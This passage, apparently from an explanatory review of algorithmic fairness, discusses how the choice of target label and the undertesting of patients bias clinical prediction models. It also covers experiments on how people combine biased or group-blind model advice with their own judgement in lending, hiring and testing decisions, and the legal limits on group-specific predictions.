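The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million of its own patients. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then kept the software's inputs and training process but changed the label to an index that combined predicted health with predicted cost. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

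The index still included cost, and a sixth of the excess remained. Chakradeo, Huynh and colleagues (2025) therefore slightly overstate the result in *Navigating fairness aspects of clinical prediction models* when they write that removing the cost-based assumptions fixed the disparity.

*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* proposes comparing candidate labels by how easily a model can learn from each group's data. Among high-risk patients, this measure differed significantly between Black and white patients when the label was cost, but not when it was chronic conditions. Among lower-risk patients, the difference was significant with every label.

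### When cost is the right target

The manufacturer had reasons to predict cost. The program was meant partly to save money, and patients with high future costs might benefit most from it. The Society of Actuaries also evaluated ten widely used tools by how well they predicted cost.

For some decisions, cost is the right target. An insurer planning next year's budget needs to know what it will spend. In the example above, an insurer that budgeted $3,000 per condition would set aside $15,000 for a Black patient whose care will cost $12,000. Recorded diagnoses can also be the right target. A hospital ordering antibiotics needs to know how many infections its doctors will diagnose and treat, because the infections they miss won't use any antibiotics.

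Choosing patients for extra care is a different decision from setting a budget. Obermeyer and colleagues point out that care-management programs don't reduce costs overall. The programs mainly prevent sudden crises that put people in hospital, and they increase spending on primary care and help at home. A program designed to prevent these crises could choose patients by avoidable costs or by a direct measure of health. Even a budget can cause harm if it determines how much care people receive. If a clinic's funding depends on its patients' predicted costs, it will get less money for Black patients than for equally ill white patients.

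Illness is also an imperfect target. Ideally, the program would choose the people it would help most, which requires comparing each person's potential outcomes with and without it. Health systems avoid this comparison by assuming that the sickest patients benefit most, but some people may be too ill for extra appointments to make much difference.

The count of chronic conditions also depends on past care, because a doctor has to diagnose a condition before it appears in the records. Black patients in the study had fewer outpatient visits than white patients (4.3 a year versus 4.9) despite being sicker. If doctors missed more of their illnesses as a result, the true gap in health was larger than the recorded one.

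### Untested patients recorded as healthy

Missed diagnoses become a more serious problem when developers treat every untested patient as healthy. Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022) explain in *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* that this is common in models of sepsis and hospital infections, whose definitions rely on laboratory tests. Developers do this because a model trained only on tested patients might not work for everyone else.

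Here H = 1 means that a doctor ordered the test, and Y = 1 means that the patient has the illness. The recorded label is Y × H, the same label that led models to inherit officers' bias in the police searches. Chang, Sjoding and Wiens call any difference between groups in how often doctors test them "disparate censorship". A group is undertested if doctors test it less often than another group at the same risk. A difference in testing rates alone doesn't show undertesting, because one group may be healthier.

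In the invented example below, the groups are equally ill and the test is always right, but doctors test 80% of the ill patients in one group and 50% in the other.

| | S = 0 | S = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Ill | 100 | 100 |
| Ill and tested, so recorded as ill | 80 | 50 |
| Ill and untested, so recorded as healthy | 20 | 50 |
| Recorded as ill and flagged by the model | 64 | 40 |
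| Ill, recorded as healthy, and flagged by the model | 4 | 10 |
| True positive rate, using the records | 80% | 80% |
| True positive rate, using actual illness | 68% | 50% |

The model satisfies equal opportunity when measured against the records, but it finds 68 of the 100 ill patients in one group and 50 of the 100 in the other. The 10 unrecorded cases it finds in the protected group count as false alarms.

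The average recorded risk is 5% in the protected group and 8% in the other, although the true risk is 10% in both. If the hospital used these averages and tested only people with a risk above 6%, it would stop testing the protected group. That group would then look even healthier in the next year's records.

### When undertesting affects a model's accuracy

Undertesting doesn't always make a model less accurate for one group than another. Chang, Sjoding and Wiens used simulated patients to study when it does. Each patient had ten attributes, which a formula turned into a risk score, and everyone with a score above 5 was ill. In the simulation, doctors tested everyone above a threshold, which could differ between groups, and 5% of those below it. The researchers trained models on 2,000 patients at a time and compared the models' predictions with whether 20,000 other patients were actually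 ill.

They used AUROC, as in the child-welfare example, to measure how well the models ranked ill patients above healthy ones within each group. They also measured how well the models ranked ill patients in each group above healthy patients in the other. The cross-group gap is the difference between the two cross-group results.

Undertesting creates no gap between the groups if they have the same mix of attributes, the same attributes carry the same risk in both, and the model can't distinguish the groups. The model may still underestimate everyone's risk.

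In the next case, the same attributes carry the same risk in both groups, but one group has more high-risk people. The table shows the simulation's results when doctors tested all the ill patients, and when they raised one group's threshold from 5 to 7.

| | AUROC, low-risk group | AUROC, high-risk group | Cross-group gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ill patients tested | 98.3% | 99.0% | 3.9 |
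| Low-risk group undertested | 97.4% | 98.4% | 5.7 |
| High-risk group undertested | 85.0% | 90.0% | 16.6 |

In the middle row, the records list nearly all of the low-risk group's ill patients as healthy, but the model does almost as well as before. Few patients in that group are ill, and the model can learn from the other group what illness looks like. The researchers prove that, under certain assumptions, undertesting the low-risk group creates no gap if the model has enough data.

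The bottom row differs because of patients with scores between 5 and 7. All of them are ill, but doctors miss most of those in the high-risk group. That group makes up more of the patients as scores rise, so recorded illness becomes rarer in this range as risk increases. The model therefore learns to rank some patients in the wrong order. The low-risk group has the lower AUROC even though doctors test all of its ill members, so we can't tell from a gap in accuracy which group doctors neglect.

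In the last case, the same attributes indicate different risks in the two groups, as when women having a heart attack have different symptoms from men. The researchers prove there is no gap if the model knows each patient's group and doctors judge each group by the symptoms that matter for that group. Doctors who looked for men's symptoms in women would fail to meet this condition. In one version of the simulation with severe undertesting, the AUROC gap was 27 points when the groups' risk patterns differed most.

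However, the gap was already 14 points when the patterns were identical, even though the theorem predicts no gap in that case. The theorem describes a model with unlimited data, but the simulated models had 2,000 records, with few recorded cases from the undertested group.

All of these results concern ranking. A hospital that tests everyone above a fixed level of predicted risk could still test too few people, even if the model ranks patients perfectly.

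### Testing rates in two hospitals

Chang, Sjoding and Wiens also looked for unequal testing in records of about 418,000 admissions to a Boston hospital. Doctors ordered a complete blood count in 73.7% of white patients' admissions and 68.2% of Black patients', and blood cultures in 15.2% of white patients' admissions and 13.0% of Black patients'. The researchers didn't adjust for how ill the patients were, so these figures can't show that Black patients were undertested.

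A follow-up paper by Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues (2024), *Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias*, made a closer comparison by matching Black and white patients on age, sex, main complaint and urgency. It covered emergency visits at the Boston hospital and a hospital in Michigan.

| White testing rate minus Black testing rate, matched patients, in percentage points | Boston | Michigan |
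|---|---|---|
| Complete blood count | +1.7 | +2.0 |
| Metabolic panel | +1.5 | +1.9 |
| Blood culture | +0.9 | +0.7 |
| Troponin (a sign of heart damage) | −2.1 | −2.2 |

Before matching, the gap in blood count testing in Boston was 9.1 points, so most of it came from differences between the patients. The remaining gaps are much smaller than the undertesting in the simulations. Doctors tested Black patients more often than white patients for heart damage, so a model that treated untested patients as healthy might understate white patients' risk of heart damage.

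It's unclear from the study how much harm unequal testing does. In Boston, the researchers found matches for only about half of Black patients' visits, and a small gap in testing among all patients could be larger among those who are ill. The urgency rating could also be biased, although the results were similar when the researchers left it out.

### Estimating the missing diagnoses

Chang and Wiens (2024), in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, developed a method for training a model when doctors have tested some groups more than others. It has four steps:

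1. Train a model of illness on tested patients only.
2. Train another model to estimate each patient's chance of being tested, ĥ, from their attributes and group.
3. Give each tested patient their real result as a label, and give each untested patient the illness model's current estimate. Call this label Q.
4. Retrain the illness model on everyone, then repeat steps 3 and 4 until the estimates settle.

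In step 4, the model chooses its predictions f to minimize the sum over all patients of

L(Q, f) + Q × L(Y × H, f × ĥ),

where L is a standard penalty for predictions that are far from the label. The first term keeps each prediction close to Q. The second compares the recorded label with f × ĥ, the predicted chance that the patient is both ill and tested. For untested patients the recorded label is zero, so this term lowers the prediction, and it does so more when ĥ is high. For example, if an untested patient has Q = 40%, the best prediction is about 30% when the chance of testing was 90%, and 39% when it was 10%.

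Like the child-welfare estimates, the method assumes that tested and untested patients with identical files are equally likely to be ill. It therefore doesn't treat going untested as a sign of good health, but it also can't correct for symptoms that doctors notice and don't record. Chang and Wiens lower the estimates to compensate for the usual labels, which lead a model to rank heavily tested patients too high compared with everyone else. The tested patients' real results limit how far the estimates can fall.

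They tried the method on simulated data in which one group was half as likely to be ill but twice as likely to be tested. Doctors tested a quarter of all patients. The median AUROC was 0.66 for a model that treated untested patients as healthy, 0.79 for the new method and 0.82 for a model trained only on tested patients. The new method was more reliable than the tested-only model across different patterns of illness, with a worst result of 0.77 compared with 0.62. It also had the smallest median gap between the groups' accuracy curves.

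The new method's advantage depended on how many patients doctors tested and which group they tested more. When doctors tested most patients, training only on tested patients was good enough, and when they tested very few, every method left large gaps. The new method also stopped beating the others on fairness when doctors tested the sicker group more often, because the ordinary labels then distort the ranking less.

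Chang and Wiens then used real records of 5,301 intensive-care patients to predict sepsis. About 90% of the patients had received a blood culture, so they treated the recorded diagnoses as true and simulated testing decisions that hid some of them. In the main comparison, the new method had a median AUROC of 0.62, close to the 0.63 of a model trained on all the diagnoses. Three of the eight other methods had smaller gaps between Black and white patients, but one of these had an AUROC of 0.34, worse than guessing, so a small gap alone doesn't show that a method predicts well.

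### What clinical papers now recommend

Chakradeo and colleagues write that developers of clinical prediction models must report on fairness, citing the TRIPOD+AI reporting guideline. With three clinicians and three patients with diabetes, they drew up questions for doctors to ask about any algorithm, such as who developed it, whether patients wanted it and whom it might harm. They apply the questions to Danish fetal growth charts, which are based on Scandinavian pregnancies. The charts may classify healthy babies of Southeast Asian descent as too small, which leads to unnecessary tests and worry.

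Other papers focus on the label a model is trained to predict. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* calls for checking whether that label is an appropriate stand-in for patients' outcomes or needs. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* recommends finding out who was tested, who was referred and which clinics confirmed their diagnoses.

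*Evaluating the Performance and Potential Bias of Predictive Models* checked screening models for a heart disease, transthyretin amyloidosis, and concluded that they carried a low risk of harm from algorithmic bias. The paper also notes that doctors miss or delay this diagnosis disproportionately often in Black patients. A fairness measure based on recorded diagnoses can't show how many cases doctors never found. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* notes that label errors can also make a model look worse for a group than it is.

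A hospital can avoid much of this bias by testing everybody. *Evaluating Bias-Mitigated Predictive Models of Perinatal Mood and Anxiety Disorders* predicts the results of routine screening for postpartum depression instead of doctors' diagnoses, because doctors are more likely to miss the illness in women from racial and ethnic minorities. The models missed a smaller share of positive screening results among minority women than among white women.

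A model that predicts illness equally well for different groups of patients may still leave some groups worse off. In *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models*, Anderson, Shaikh and colleagues (2026) studied UTICalc, a calculator that helps doctors decide whether a feverish child under two needs a urine test. The test usually requires an uncomfortable catheter, but doctors who skip the test may miss an infection. The original version used race as an input and recommended fewer tests for Black children. A later version replaced race with the child's history of infections and how long the fever had lasted.

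The new version came significantly closer to equal opportunity. It newly recommended a test for 27 of 112 Black children and stopped recommending one for 7. Among 180 other children, it newly recommended a test for 8 and stopped recommending one for 35. The researchers then estimated the value of the outcomes that would follow, including treatment with antibiotics and untreated infections. The racial gap in this value roughly halved, but the change wasn't statistically significant. Anderson and colleagues conclude that developers should check patients' outcomes as well as predictions. However, they valued each outcome by what insurers or patients would pay for the care, so their measure of patients' welfare again depends on cost.

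## Predictions handed back to a biased decision-maker

A calculator like UTICalc only recommends a urine test, and a doctor decides whether to do one. Call screeners, judges and loan officers also often see a model's score and then decide for themselves. A fairness test of the score doesn't cover the decisions they make with it.

*On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions* (2021), by Talia Gillis, Bryce McLaughlin and Jann Spiess, compares automation, where an organization acts on the prediction directly, with assistance, where the prediction informs a person who still decides. Its main theorem, a disparity reversal, is that removing group membership from a model can shrink the gap between groups under automation but widen it under assistance. This reversal is unrelated to the bias reversal that Rambachan and Roth found, which comes from whose outcomes enter the training records.

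### An officer who exaggerates a real difference

The theorem is about a decision-maker who starts with an exaggerated belief about how much two groups differ, then updates that belief using the machine's prediction. The numbers below are invented.

A loan officer is considering applicants whose files are identical except for group membership. The two groups are the same size, and Y = 1 means that an applicant would repay. In fact, 80% of the S = 0 applicants and 70% of the protected group would repay, but the officer believes the figures are 80% and 50%. The higher the officer's estimate of an applicant's chance of repaying, the more likely the officer is to approve the loan (H = 1).

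The bank can give the officer predictions from one of two models. The group-specific model predicts 80% for one group and 70% for the other, while the group-blind model predicts 75% for everybody.

| Estimated chance of repaying | S = 0 | S = 1 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer alone | 80% | 50% | 30 points |
| Group-specific model alone | 80% | 70% | 10 points |
| Group-blind model alone | 75% | 75% | none |
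| Officer with the group-specific model | 80% | 60% | 20 points |
| Officer with the group-blind model | 85% | 55% | 30 points |

The last two rows assume that the officer trusts the model and their own beliefs equally. With the group-specific model, the officer's estimate for the protected group rises from 50% to 60%, halfway to the model's estimate of 70%.

The group-blind model is harder to learn from. The officer's beliefs imply that 65% of all applicants repay, while the model predicts 75%. The officer moves halfway, to 70%, but the prediction doesn't show which group did better than expected. So the officer raises the estimates for both groups by 5 points, which leaves the 30-point gap between them unchanged.

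In general, let d be the gap the officer believes in, δ the true gap, and k the weight the officer gives the model, from 0 to 1. The gap in the officer's estimates is

- (1 − k)d + kδ with the group-specific model,
- d with the group-blind model.

Removing group membership from the model lowers the gap from δ to zero if the model decides alone, but raises it by k(d − δ) if a person decides with the model's help. In the example, both changes are 10 points.

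### When the reversal fails

The arithmetic needs several things to be true of the officer, and some of them are doubtful.

**The officer knows each applicant's group.** Otherwise the exaggerated belief has nothing to act on.

**The belief exaggerates the true gap.** An officer who thought that 75% of the protected group repaid would underestimate the true gap. The group-specific model would then widen the gap in the officer's estimates from 5 points to 7.5.

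**The example assumes the officer is equally unsure about both groups.** Suppose instead that the officer has dealt with S = 0 applicants for years and is certain of their 80% rate. If the overall rate turns out higher than expected, the officer attributes the difference to the protected group and raises only that group's estimate, to 60%. The group-blind model now works as well as the group-specific one. But if the overall rate had been lower than expected, the officer would have lowered only the protected group's estimate, and the group-blind model would have made things worse than no model at all.

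**The officer understands what the group-blind figure means.** This condition is probably the most likely to fail. An officer might take 75% as a prediction about the particular applicant and average it with their own estimate. The resulting estimates would be 77.5% and 62.5%. That 15-point gap is smaller than the 20-point gap the group-specific model leaves, so removing group membership helps when an officer reads the figure this way.

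Information can correct an officer's mistaken belief about repayment rates, but it won't do much about an officer who simply dislikes a group. In the abstract for a later version of the work, Gillis (2025) models the decision-maker's preferences as well as their beliefs. The conclusion is still that leaving out group information may fail to reduce disparities and can increase them "in certain contexts".

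### Guessing scores on a math test

Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) tested the idea in an online experiment that they registered in advance. Each participant, a US adult, saw up to 12 profiles of people who had earlier taken a six-question math test, and guessed how well each person had done. The profiles gave gender, age and whether the person had a four-year college degree. Participants earned more for accurate guesses, under a rule that made an honest best guess the most profitable answer.

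The "machine" was just an average of other test-takers' scores, which participants saw next to each profile. The researchers varied whose scores went into it.

| The average covers test-takers who share the person's… | Planned participants, genders pooled | Planned participants, same gender only |
|---|---|---|
| (no other characteristic) | 125 | 125 |
| age range | 375 | 375 |
| age range and college degree | 125 | 125 |

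The researchers also made two sets of profiles that were identical except that the genders were swapped. Any average difference between the guesses for men and women therefore came from how participants treated gender, not from differences in age or education.

They predicted that same-gender averages would raise the guesses for women relative to men, and these averages did reduce the average gender gap in the guesses. A fairness rule that hid gender from the machine would have left women worse off here.

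The experiment supports the practical claim better than it supports the theory behind it. Every participant was told the overall average score, so no group made its guesses without help. The design can show that same-gender averages did better than pooled ones, but not that pooled averages leave an exaggerated belief unchanged, as the formula implies. The plan compared the gap in participants' guesses with the true gap in scores, but didn't include asking them what they believed about men and women before they saw any averages. Also, a participant who sees a dozen same-gender averages in a row may gradually learn how small the difference is, whereas the officer in the example updates once.

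The guesses also had no effect on the test-takers. Recruiters and bankers choose between people, and they may have stronger views about whom they want.

### Recruiters and bankers with two kinds of advice

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger experiment with 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking in Italy and Germany. The applicants were played by 528 members of the public, who added up numbers for five minutes as a stand-in for work and decided how much of a loan to pay back. The professionals then saw 12 pairs of these applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. Their pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed.

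About a third of the professionals had no advice. Another third saw grades from a "generic" model that used gender and nationality, and the rest saw grades from a "fair" model that left both out. This is close to the comparison in the theorem, but the result was different:

- Without advice, the professionals favoured women over otherwise similar men.
- With the group-blind model, this preference disappeared.
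- With the group-specific model, which strongly favoured men, they discriminated against women.

The group-specific model also led to discrimination against Italian applicants. The group-blind model did not reduce bias by nationality.

The formula explains part of this. The professionals leaned towards women and the model leaned towards men, so group-specific advice pulled their choices past equality to favouring men, rather than correcting an exaggerated gap. It's harder to explain why the group-blind model changed anything, since the officer in the theorem would have kept the original preference. These professionals behaved more like the officer who takes a group-blind figure as a statement about the individual, or perhaps the grades for education and income drew their attention away from gender.

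They didn't follow either model closely. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the advice. They were no more likely to follow the fair model than the generic one, despite being told that relying on the generic one might lead them to discriminate. Their own stated preferences for men or women, or for Germans or Italians, influenced their choices to about the same degree in all three conditions.

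*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), the full report on the experiment, adds interviews that suggest why oversight had so little effect. Participants generally put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and wanted clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation.

### Following biased advice almost exactly

In another experiment, people followed the advice much more closely. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (*No Thoughts Just AI*, 2025) asked 528 people in the United States to screen résumés for 16 occupations. In each round, participants had four minutes to choose three of five men to interview. Four of the men were qualified, two of them white and two Black, Asian or Hispanic, and the fifth was clearly unqualified. Anyone who avoided the unqualified candidate had to pick more white candidates than non-white ones, or the reverse.

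The researchers made up the recommendations, but for the moderate level of bias they copied the racial preferences that three real language models had shown when ranking résumés. The table gives the results for high-status jobs, such as nurse practitioner and construction manager.

| Recommendations | Advice that favoured white candidates | Estimated chance that participants chose more white candidates |
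|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately in favour of white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Strongly in favour of white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderately in favour of non-white candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Strongly in favour of non-white candidates | 0% | 9% |

People who showed no racial preference on their own adopted nearly all of the model's preference. When the advice strongly favoured non-white candidates for high-status jobs, even people who called the recommendations poor were about 45 percentage points less likely to choose a majority of white candidates than with no advice.

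The study's design explains part of this. The four serious candidates were about equally qualified, so participants had little reason to reject a recommendation and may have used it to break a tie. They received the same fee whatever they chose, and nobody warned them that the model might be biased. The professionals in Italy and Germany had money at stake, had been warned, and could see differences between the applicants. Real recruiters may be somewhere in between, since they often have several good candidates and little time.

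An implicit association test is a timed sorting task meant to reveal unconscious associations. Taking one before the screening seemed to raise the selection of candidates who went against racial stereotypes by about 13%, but none of the individual comparisons behind that figure was statistically significant.

Evidence from real institutions is also mixed. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) reviews two cases with opposite results. Call screeners in Allegheny County narrowed the gap between Black and white children in how often calls led to an investigation, from the 20% it would have been under the county's screening tool alone to 9%. Judges with discretion over pretrial detention widened racial disparities. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) found that recruiters on a real recruitment platform who searched by hand produced lists fairer by gender than the AI's, and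 that more deliberation by people led to fairer results.

None of these field comparisons shows how the same people would have decided with a different kind of prediction. But they are evidence against any general rule that people correct a model's bias or always add to it.

### If the law forbids group-specific predictions

A bank persuaded by the loan example might still be unable to act on it. US lenders may not use an applicant's race or sex in a credit score. In the European Union, data on race or ethnic origin are a special category of personal data. Organizations need one of the specific grounds in Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation, such as explicit consent, to process them, according to a briefing by the European Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2025).

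The group-specific model is also open to a moral objection, because it gives a protected applicant a lower score than someone else with the same file. It improves matters only because the officer would otherwise have done something worse, and an applicant who would certainly have repaid may find that a weak justification.

One alternative is to hide group membership from the officer too, which closes the gap entirely in the example. *Discrimination, Rejection, and Willingness to Apply* (Boring, Coffman and colleagues, 2026) reports a further benefit from an online experiment where participants played recruiters and candidates for a coding task. People who didn't fit the stereotype for the job were more likely to apply when résumés left out gender and age. But a bank can't hide much in a face-to-face interview, and Isley and colleagues found that a model could usually tell a man's application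 from a woman's even without names and pronouns.

The bank could also correct the officer's belief without changing individual predictions, perhaps by explaining in training that 70% of protected applicants repay, not 50%. In the first row of the math-test experiment, some participants similarly saw only the average score for each gender. This approach keeps group membership out of the model but encourages officers to use group averages when they judge individuals, which the law may forbid just as firmly. Ravishankar and colleagues' network would have the same problem if its recommended correction was for caseworkers to treat the groups differently.

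Letting the group-blind model decide alone would also remove the gap, but regulators are increasingly restricting fully automated decisions. *Regulating for "humans-in-the-loop"* (Gillis, 2022) describes a Canadian directive that requires a human to make the final decision in high-impact federal cases, and a European right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing. The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, requires human oversight of high-risk systems.

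Gillis objects that such rules require a human decision-maker but then mostly test the algorithm alone. An auditor who tested only the group-blind loan model would find no gap, even though the officers using it still rated the protected group 30 points lower. Gillis wants regulators to assess the person and the model together. A bank could do this by randomly assigning officers different versions of the advice, or none, and comparing the loans they approve. It would need to record applicants' group membership for the audit, but could withhold those records from both the model and the officers.
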